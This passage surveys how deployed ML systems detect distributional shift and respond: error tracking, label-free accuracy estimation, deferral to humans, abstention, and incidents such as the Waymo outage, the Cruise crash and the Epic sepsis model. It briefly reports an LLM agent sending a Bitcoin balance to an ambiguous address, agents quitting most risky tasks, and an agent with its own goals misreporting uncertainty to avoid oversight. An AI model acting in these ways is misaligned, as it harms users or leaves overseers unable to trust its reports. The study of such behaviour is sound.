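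Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid the problem with confidence limits that hold at every moment at once. Before deployment, developers compute an upper limit U on the error rate under p0 and choose a tolerance, the largest rise they are willing to ignore. As labels arrive, they keep updating a lower limit L on the error rate in use. They raise an alarm when

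L > U + tolerance

The probability that the method ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, however often users check. It works for any bounded loss and makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and the new data may keep changing.

Suppose a model had a 5% error rate on held-out data, with an upper limit of 7.5%, and the developers tolerate an increase of five percentage points. The alarm then sounds when L passes 12.5%. If the error rate jumps to 20%, about 330 labels are enough for a single planned check, by Hoeffding's inequality. If it rises only to 14%, the number is about 8,200. Limits that hold at all times need more labels, while limits that adapt to how much the losses vary can need fewer. Because the developers don't know the original error rate exactly, an error rate of 11% would probably never trigger the alarm, even though it exceeds the tolerated 10%.

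In an experiment on MNIST, Podkopaev and Ramdas treated a ten-point rise in the error rate as harmful. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the picture was consistently harmful, though it looks like the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, the model gave each picture a set of possible labels, and the researchers monitored how often the set contained the right one. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently caused an alarm.

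When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can delay an alarm. If a model has a 5% error rate on its first 10,000 labelled inputs and 30% on all later ones, the average reaches 12.5% only after about 4,300 more inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with every observation and raising an alarm if any of the tests detects a problem. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm. For δ = 5%, that minimum is only 20 observations, so developers would have to choose a much smaller δ.

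Later work tries to shorten the delay before an alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a scheme whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's method as its benchmark and aims to raise correct alarms sooner.

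These guarantees are strong because they use labels in place of the assumptions other methods need. They still require labels for a fair sample of inputs. A bank that blocks suspicious purchases, for example, would track its error rate only on the purchases it let through.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Unsupervised risk estimation, which Amodei and colleagues singled out in 2016, is an attempt to do the same task without new labels. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian introduced the problem and a first way of solving it in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (2010).

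Their approach assumes that developers know how common each answer is in the new data. The earlier screening test, which is right for 90% of sick and 90% of healthy people, shows why this helps. If the test is equally accurate for both groups, with error rate e, and a share q of people are sick, then

share of positive results = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

In the town where 1% of people are sick, 10.8% test positive. Anyone who knows that q is 1% can solve the equation and find that e is 10%, without knowing who is sick. But someone who assumes that q is still 10%, as in the first town, will estimate e at 1%. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010), a sequel from the same group, found similarly that with news articles, small mistakes about how common the classes were had little effect, while large ones made the method ineffective.

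*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) replaced this assumption with one about independence. The method requires each input to have three parts, or views, that are independent once the right answer is fixed. For a diagnostic model, these might be a blood test, a scan and a questionnaire. Among patients with the disease, knowing the blood result must not help predict the scan result, and the same must hold among healthy patients. The model must also add up separate scores from the three views.

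If the scores from the three views usually favour the same diagnosis, they are probably right, and if they often conflict, at least some are wrong. Steinhardt and Liang turn this into equations that relate averages over unlabelled data to the average loss. The new data can differ completely from the training data, as long as the independence holds. The method covers losses that penalise confident mistakes more heavily, and it extends to sequences. The number of inputs it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes.

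The independence can fail even in simple cases. Some people write an open 4 and others a closed one, so the top and bottom halves of the image are related even though the digit is the same. Steinhardt and Liang can allow for this by treating writing style as another hidden variable, but then the views must be independent given the style. No version of the method can detect that two labels have swapped meanings, so the method reports the lowest risk that any matching of labels would give, which they call the optimistic risk.

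### Three classifiers that agree

Separate classifiers can play the same role as the three views. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* shows that if several classifiers make independent errors, their error rates can be calculated exactly from how often they agree.

Take three classifiers, A, B and C, that each answer "yes" or "no". With accuracies a and b, A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

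agreement of A and B = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Write u = 2a − 1, v = 2b − 1 and w = 2c − 1, which are 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The formula then becomes

2 × (agreement of A and B) − 1 = uv

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then uv = 0.48, uw = 0.32 and vw = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives u² = 0.64, so u = 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. Then v = 0.6 and w = 0.4, so B is right 80% of the time and C 70%.

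The equations have a second solution, with every sign reversed, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. To rule it out, engineers have to assume that the classifiers do better than guessing, but this assumption would be false if the labels swapped meanings.

Now suppose 20% of the inputs are of a new kind that all three classifiers get wrong, while everything else stays the same. The classifiers agree on all the new inputs, so agreement rises. The last column of the table shows what happens if all three get the new inputs right instead.

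| | Original data | 20% that all get wrong | 20% that all get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 74% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| A and C agree | 66% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| B and C agree | 62% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Estimated accuracy of A, B, C | 90%, 80%, 70% | 91%, 85%, 78% | 91%, 85%, 78% |
| True accuracy of A, B, C | 90%, 80%, 70% | 72%, 64%, 56% | 92%, 84%, 76% |

In the middle column, each classifier has become much less accurate, but its estimated accuracy has risen. The last two columns have the same agreement rates, so no calculation based on agreement can distinguish them.

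Amodei and colleagues expected assumptions like independence to be easier to test than covariate shift, and they were partly right. Four classifiers have six pairwise agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so engineers can check whether any four accuracies would produce those rates if the errors were independent. A poor fit shows that the errors aren't independent, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers share mistakes or right answers.

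Networks trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes. *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) concludes that real datasets and classifiers violate most of the assumptions behind these early methods. It rates a 2016 Bayesian method more highly. That method infers the right answers and the error rates together, and its estimates are usually within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

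### A threshold on confidence

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe a simpler method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only one classifier. If the classifier gets 10% of held-out familiar inputs wrong, they find the confidence level that 10% of those inputs fall below, say 62%. If 25% of new inputs fall below 62%, they estimate that the classifier gets 25% of the new inputs wrong. The method works as long as the share of inputs below the threshold still matches the error rate, even if the classifier's stated confidence is inaccurate.

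They compared ATC with four alternatives, two of which appear in the table. One estimates accuracy as the average stated confidence, and the other estimates error as how often two networks trained on the same data disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last four rows come from tests in which each class covers several kinds of thing. In the "new kinds" tests, the classifier might have learned "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others.

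| Data | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 4.9 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Living things, same kinds | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, same kinds | 10.3 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
| Objects, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

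ATC did better than all four alternatives on these data, but its error is largest where the inputs are most novel, a weakness Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy can be determined from unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the shift already determine the right answers. A method that works for one kind of shift must therefore fail for others.

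Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 30% of those without. A model that predicts flu whenever there is a fever is wrong for 20% of patients. The share of patients with a fever then falls from 60% to 36%. If this is because the clinic told people with a fever to stay at home, whatever their illness, it is covariate shift and the error rate falls to 17%. If it is because flu has become rarer, it is label shift and the error rate rises to 28%. The clinic's unlabelled records are the same in both cases, so the clinic can't tell from them whether the model has become more or less accurate.

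### A line through many models

Researchers noticed that when they plotted many neural networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points often lay close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rates at which pairs of networks agree often lie on a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can find that line and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

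For example, suppose two networks that agree on 90% of old inputs agree on 75% of new ones, and another two go from 80% to 60%. The line through these points is

new = 1.5 × old − 60

A network with 86% accuracy on old data should then have about 69% on new data. According to the paper, the method beat earlier ones. Developers can also check the method by seeing whether the agreement rates lie on a line. The pattern held across a wide range of networks and datasets, but the paper does not claim it is universal.

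The three classifiers show how the check can pass when the estimate is wrong. If all three get the same 20% of inputs wrong, their agreement rates lie exactly on the line new = 0.8 × old + 20. Applied to accuracy, this line predicts 92%, 84% and 76%. The true accuracies are 72%, 64% and 56%, which lie on a line with the same slope but an intercept of zero. The method is reliable only if networks that fail on new data also start to disagree. Experiments can show that this happens for known shifts, but not that it will happen for a shift that hasn't been seen yet.

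### How far this meets the 2016 request

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set the goal of a single method that could estimate or bound performance on new distributions across several kinds of task. ATC makes some progress on estimation. The same simple procedure gave estimates within five percentage points of the true accuracy on most of the standard image collections and within two on product reviews, although Garg and colleagues did not test it on speech.

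One can compare these errors with the error from labelling a random sample of inputs. If a model's true accuracy is near 50%, an estimate from n random labels is off by about 40/√n percentage points on average. ATC's average error of 0.8 points on ImageNet's natural changes is therefore about what 2,500 labels would give. Its error of 18.3 points on new kinds of object, where a warning matters most, is about what five labels would give.

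More recent methods refine the signals but still rely on assumptions. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines a model's confidence with how widely its predictions spread over the classes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method that usually estimates a detector's error rate to within ten percentage points. The method compares predictions with the class frequencies in the training data, which keeps it stable when the predictions drift but could presumably make its estimates wrong if the true frequencies changed. Its estimates are accurate enough to reveal that a detector's performance has collapsed, but not to show whether its accuracy has slipped from 95% to 90%.

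*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied accuracy estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, changes from different sources can coincide, as when a hospital starts seeing older patients in the same month that one of its sensors begins to fail.

Bounds on a model's error after a shift are much harder to obtain than estimates. An estimate that was off by an average of two points on past shifts could be off by much more on the next one. Ben-David and colleagues' bound does limit the model's error, but it contains a term, λ, which *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) confirms cannot generally be estimated without labels from the new setting.

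A bound can hold under every possible shift but may be useless. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies systems that answer with a set of labels likely to include the right one. Without new labels, such a system has to allow for every way the labels might fit the new inputs, so it includes unnecessary labels. More unlabelled data doesn't shrink the sets. Assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift can shrink them, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

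Tracking with labels is the only method in use that gives a bound on the error rate under any shift. The 2016 paper assumed "little or no" labelled data from the new setting, but the difference between little and none is large. A hospital could get such a bound from a few hundred randomly chosen scans with their true diagnoses. It may well get a closer estimate from 200,000 unlabelled scans, but it could not check whether that estimate was closer.

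## What a system should do once it detects a shift

A warning that a model is outside its competence prevents harm only if the system or its operators act on it. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a system could ask a person, follow a conservative policy, or gather more information. They noted that it may be unclear what to ask when an output has many parts, such as a long transcript, and that there may be no time to ask in an emergency.

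"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave mostly everyday examples of gathering information. A robot that can't make out speech in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker, or practise understanding accented speech before it has to rely on that skill. An agent unsure about a dangerous chemical reaction could try it in a controlled setting first. People routinely do such things, but learning agents at the time made little effort to gather information this way, perhaps because the games they trained in were too simple to require it. The paper called this challenge "mostly unexplored".

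### The cost of an error and the cost of a question

The standard rule for when to pass a case to a person comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, who analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If p is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, the system should refer the case when

p × cost of an error > cost of a referral

If an error costs 20 and a referral costs 1, the system should refer whenever p exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

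| True chance of error | Average cost if the model answers | Cost of a referral |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 15% | 3.00 | 1 |

The rule requires the true chance of error, but the system has only the model's estimate. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance of error on every case, and this is accurate until a shift raises the true chance to 15%. The estimate stays at 2%, so the system never refers a case, and its average loss is 3 per case instead of the 1 it would lose by referring every case.

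Developers could lower the threshold to 1% as a precaution, so that the system refers every case. This costs 0.60 more per case than necessary on familiar data but saves 2 per case on shifted data, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 23% of cases are shifted. Checking a random sample of answers is a better way to tell whether the stated figure still holds.

### When the helper also makes mistakes

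Chow's rule in this form assumes that the person who receives the case is always right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called their approach learning to defer. The system learns from examples that record both the right answer and the human expert's answer, so it can estimate whether it or the expert is more likely to be right about a given case. The decision might look like this, with the same costs as before and invented error rates.

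| Scan | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Cost if the model answers | Cost if the doctor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fracture | 4% | 10% | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Rare tumour | 20% | 5% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Blurred image | 20% | 20% | 4.00 | 5.00 |

A system that assumed a perfect doctor would refer both the tumour and the blurred image. Once it accounts for the doctor's mistakes, it should refer only the tumour, because the doctor is no better than the model at reading the blurred image. For that image, it should probably gather more information by taking another picture.

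Learning to defer makes good use of a helper under p0, but the rule that decides who answers is also a learned model. A new scanner could raise the model's error rate on fractures to 30% without changing any of the rule's inputs, and the rule would keep sending fractures to the model. The helper can change too, for instance when an inexperienced doctor takes over the night shift.

### Robots that ask

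A robot that asks a question also has to know which options it is choosing between. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method in which a language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one, both may seem plausible. The robot discards the unlikely options, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks for help.

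KnowNo decides what counts as unlikely using conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The developers first collect a few hundred situations in which they know the right step. Suppose they want the set to contain the right step 85% of the time. If the model gave the right step a probability of at least 0.25 in 85% of those situations, the robot keeps every option with a probability of 0.25 or more. It would keep both the plastic bowl, at 0.48, and the metal one, at 0.45, and ask for help.

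This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it requires new situations to come from the same source as the ones the developers collected. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the right step might reach the 0.25 threshold only 60% of the time, so the robot would often discard it and sometimes act on a single wrong option without asking. KnowNo therefore handles ambiguous instructions better than distributional shift.

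Some successors try to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the language model consult stored examples of sound reasoning about similar tasks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) deals with shift more directly. Its robot uses people's feedback to adjust its threshold during deployment, so it asks more often when its predictions start to miss. Like tracking a model's error rate, this requires some feedback from the new setting.

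### Avoiding irreparable mistakes with a mentor

Chow's rule minimises average loss, which is reasonable when an organisation can absorb individual errors, but no later gain makes up for a fatal one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a stricter measure. On each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent's score is the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them.

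The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. The researchers want it to become nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole run while asking the mentor on a shrinking share of steps.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 short sections. Each section has its own right action, and learning one doesn't help the agent infer the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the right action in at most about a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of about one in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

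Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume what they call local generalization, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety from using the mentor's action for x′ at x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

A cut that a surgeon would make in one patient should be almost as safe in another patient with nearly the same anatomy.

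Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. On most steps it picks a policy at random according to the weights, then checks whether the mentor has ever taken the proposed action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving the weights. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

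As the number of steps T grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps with a question fall to zero. How fast they fall depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million steps, that gives the following.

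| Features | Factor for extra risk | Factor for share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The constants could be large and real problems may be easier than the worst case, so these factors are not forecasts. But they show that the guarantee is of little use for a robot whose camera supplies thousands of features, unless a few of those features contain everything relevant.

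The result is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may become just as careless. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. They suggest that an OOD detector could perform the similarity check. The agent would then inherit the detector's mistakes, and would not ask the mentor about a dangerous situation that has the features of a safe one.

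### Abstaining without a mentor

A system that detects a shift may have nobody to ask for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only follow a policy it has already learned or do nothing. For example, a delivery drone that learned to fly in still air can either fly as it learned to or stay on the ground. The reward for a flight is at most 1, but it can be negative by any amount. Staying on the ground always gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal how the flight would have gone.

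The drone has to be cautious from the first day, because if it always flies then, whatever the wind, its expected loss can be infinite. But if every day is extremely windy, no strategy, however cautious, can do well in all cases, because flying in such wind might be profitable or ruinous and the drone can't find out which without trying. This resembles the hospital's problem with its older patients, except that the drone could learn the answer by risking a crash.

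The algorithm sets a limit on how unfamiliar an input may be, and the agent always abstains beyond it. The limit grows slowly, as ln T, where T is the planned number of decisions, so for a million flights it is about 14 units of wind. Below the limit, the drone divides wind speeds into narrow bands. It flies in each band until it has evidence that flying there loses on average, and then stays on the ground in that wind. If each day's wind is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the drone's average shortfall compared with the best policy falls to zero as T grows.

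The drone still makes mistakes below the limit, where the researchers assume losses are bad but bearable. They also assume that the reward changes only gradually as the input becomes less familiar, and that the agent knows the maximum rate of change. Ice on the rotors could make the change abrupt, because a drop of one degree may turn a safe flight into a crash. The researchers acknowledge that no loss in their model is strictly irreparable, since enough later flights could make up for it. The most important assumption for practice may be that doing nothing is always safe.

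### Picking the moment to ask

Both algorithms rely on a measure of unfamiliarity to determine when the agent should be careful. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such measures in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the right instead of to the coin. They trained an ordinary agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an "expert" on levels with the coin in random places. The ordinary agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could ask the expert which move to make next.

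Five of the triggers measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. All of them improved its results, but the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The researchers therefore tried an anomaly detector that examined either the picture on the screen or the agent's internal features. The version that examined internal features did better than the triggers based on uncertainty.

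However, asking at random moments did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random timing helped because many questions came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

The researchers showed that better timing was possible by training two further triggers on the test levels themselves, which real developers usually can't do. Both did far better than any of the other methods. The trigger that received the screen image fired 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that received only the agent's internal features fired less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to fire near ledges, where the coin often lay. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent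 the coin, in which case no method that relies on them could detect that the coin had moved.

A later study by the same group added a maze game. Langosco and colleagues had originally trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that sophisticated OOD detectors were again poor at noticing the change in these two games. They did worse than a simple rule that the agent should ask for help if it has worked on a level for a while without solving it.

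The clock has an advantage over the detectors because it doesn't depend on what the agent's network represents. A level that goes on too long is evidence that something is wrong, whatever the cause. But the rule works only where failure takes longer than success. A warehouse robot that puts a parcel on the wrong shelf finishes on time, so a clock would not flag it. The rule also lets the agent act on its wrong goal for a while before the clock flags a problem, which is harmless in a maze but could do serious harm elsewhere.

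### Telling language-model agents to quit

A system that notices a problem may still respond carelessly. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to move a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. In one run, the agent recognised the ambiguity, reasoned that being helpful meant completing the task, and chose the first address.

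The researchers tested 12 language models on 144 tasks in which the user means no harm but leaves out something important. Another language model simulated the bank accounts, door locks and other tools, and set up situations likely to cause mistakes. A language model also scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Each tested model worked with no option to quit, with permission to quit at any time, and with an order to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any available action. The order also forbade quitting if the model could first learn more through safe actions.

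Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The order raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results varied widely between models, and the table shows four of the models.

| Model | Safety without the option | Safety with the order | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
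| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The six open models mostly ignored the instruction to quit, gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. The average loss of helpfulness was therefore small partly because these models seldom quit. GPT-5 was fairly safe without quitting often, and it was far more helpful than Claude 4 Sonnet throughout.

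Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained about as helpful as before, but its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The scenarios were all risky by design, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent would abandon an ordinary, clear request. It also tests responses to missing information more than to distributional shift.

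The researchers describe quitting as a coarse response and would prefer agents that ask for the missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that training can improve how agents do this. It scores an agent by combining precision, the share of its questions that were worth asking, with recall, the share of necessary questions that it asked, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything or about nothing. Training with a reward based on this score improved both measures on new tasks, and the agents completed more of those tasks. Training only on database queries improved the questions agents asked in software engineering, and training only on software engineering improved their questions about database queries. This is evidence of a general skill, although both fields involve writing code.

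These methods rely on the agent to report its doubts honestly. Plaut concedes that an agent with goals of its own would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He proposes asking for help as part of training, so that the agent remains unsure what its developers want and has a reason to find out. He does not propose it as a way to catch an agent that is already hiding something.

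### When too many systems ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets, some at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo said a few days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm this choice, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer.

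In this case, the cars detected that the dark lights were unusual, but their response failed. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that it would now give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

Sceptics of asking for help object that human helpers don't scale. This problem is particularly awkward when a shift affects every car at once, as in the power cut, because a company can plan for the average number of questions but then face a sudden peak. Suppose ten helpers each need a minute per request. Together they clear ten a minute, so they cope easily with eight. If 50 a minute arrive instead, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that asks then will wait 40 minutes. A guarantee that the average rate of questions falls to zero, like the one for the mentor algorithm, doesn't rule out such peaks.

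If cars share the answers they get, a helper who confirms that a district has lost power could answer the question for every car there. But if the helper is wrong, every car makes the same mistake. Plaut argues that an agent that asks only when it needs to is still much easier to supervise than one that needs constant watching, and that in high-stakes work nobody should deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise. He expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to deploy such agents anyway, which is one of his reasons for studying agents that abstain without help.

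People are also slow to respond. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in the ten seconds a helper might need to look at a picture and decide. Asking for help therefore works in an emergency only if the car can first do something safe by itself and then wait. Waymo's cars did that by stopping, which protected their passengers but blocked the road.

### When the fallback causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 miles per hour. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision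 and so made the car pull out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was.

The car detected the collision, so it did not fail completely silently, but it misidentified the type of collision and did not detect the person underneath. It then pulled over, which was the correct response to the type of collision it had identified. Pulling over is a fallback policy, a simple behaviour that engineers consider safe when something has gone wrong. It is probably better than blocking a lane after most collisions, but it was seriously harmful with a person under the car.

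The rule for comparing expected harms from the start of this section can show why a small doubt should have mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying in the lane carries a 1% chance of a second crash with a harm of 100, and that pulling over with a person underneath does a harm of 10,000. The expected harm of staying is 1, so pulling over is worse whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.01%. A car that had just hit something it couldn't identify would rarely have grounds to be that sure no one was there. Cruise responded with a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary in a crash like this one.

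Both accidents involved cars that stopped or tried to stop somewhere safer, but neither response is safe everywhere. A car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, for example, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers plan the response to each alert before deployment, including what the system does immediately, how people will assess the alert's effect, and how they will fix the cause. A plan for driverless cars would have to cover what happens when a thousand cars raise the same alert, and what a car must check before it moves again after a crash. To make that check, the car needs a sensor that can see underneath it. Otherwise, it has to stay put until a person has looked.

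## Failures in deployed systems and who noticed them

Anyone in the street can see driverless taxis blocking a junction, but when a hospital's prediction model overlooks a patient, nobody sees a sign of it, because the patient gets no alert, like most other patients. Failures of deployed systems are still best documented in medicine, because hospitals record what happened to each patient and researchers can later compare these outcomes with the model's predictions.

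### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Doctors had usually recognised the cases it did catch, so it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not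 received antibiotics in time.

Researchers outside the company discovered these problems, which were not visible in the model's output, by using data on the patients' outcomes. They published their findings about three years after the model's release.

It is less clear that anything had shifted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis in its training data. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Suppose a patient deteriorates at 10 a.m. and a doctor orders antibiotics at 2 p.m. Under Epic's definition, a score that rises at 1:55 p.m. counts as an early warning, even though it comes almost four hours after the patient deteriorated. Singh does not call Epic's analysis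 wrong, but he says the definition behind it is of little use to hospitals.

The two sets of figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from distributional shift, because the Michigan researchers changed both the hospital and the definition. A later evaluation, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), comes closer to separating the two causes. It covered 77,000 adults at the university's own hospitals. The model appeared accurate if the researchers counted predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected it. Because the hospital and patients stayed the same and only the timing of the predictions differed, this suggests that the model was flawed from the start, having partly learned to repeat the doctors' suspicions.

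Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results on 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. Individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not know where in this range it fell.

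#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients, and a newer definition of sepsis. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. If so, the first model was also subject to an unusual concept shift, in which doctors changed how they defined sepsis while the patients stayed the same.

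Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each health system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
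| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at all four hospitals. This time the results also roughly agree with the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But even though all four had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan and not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected.

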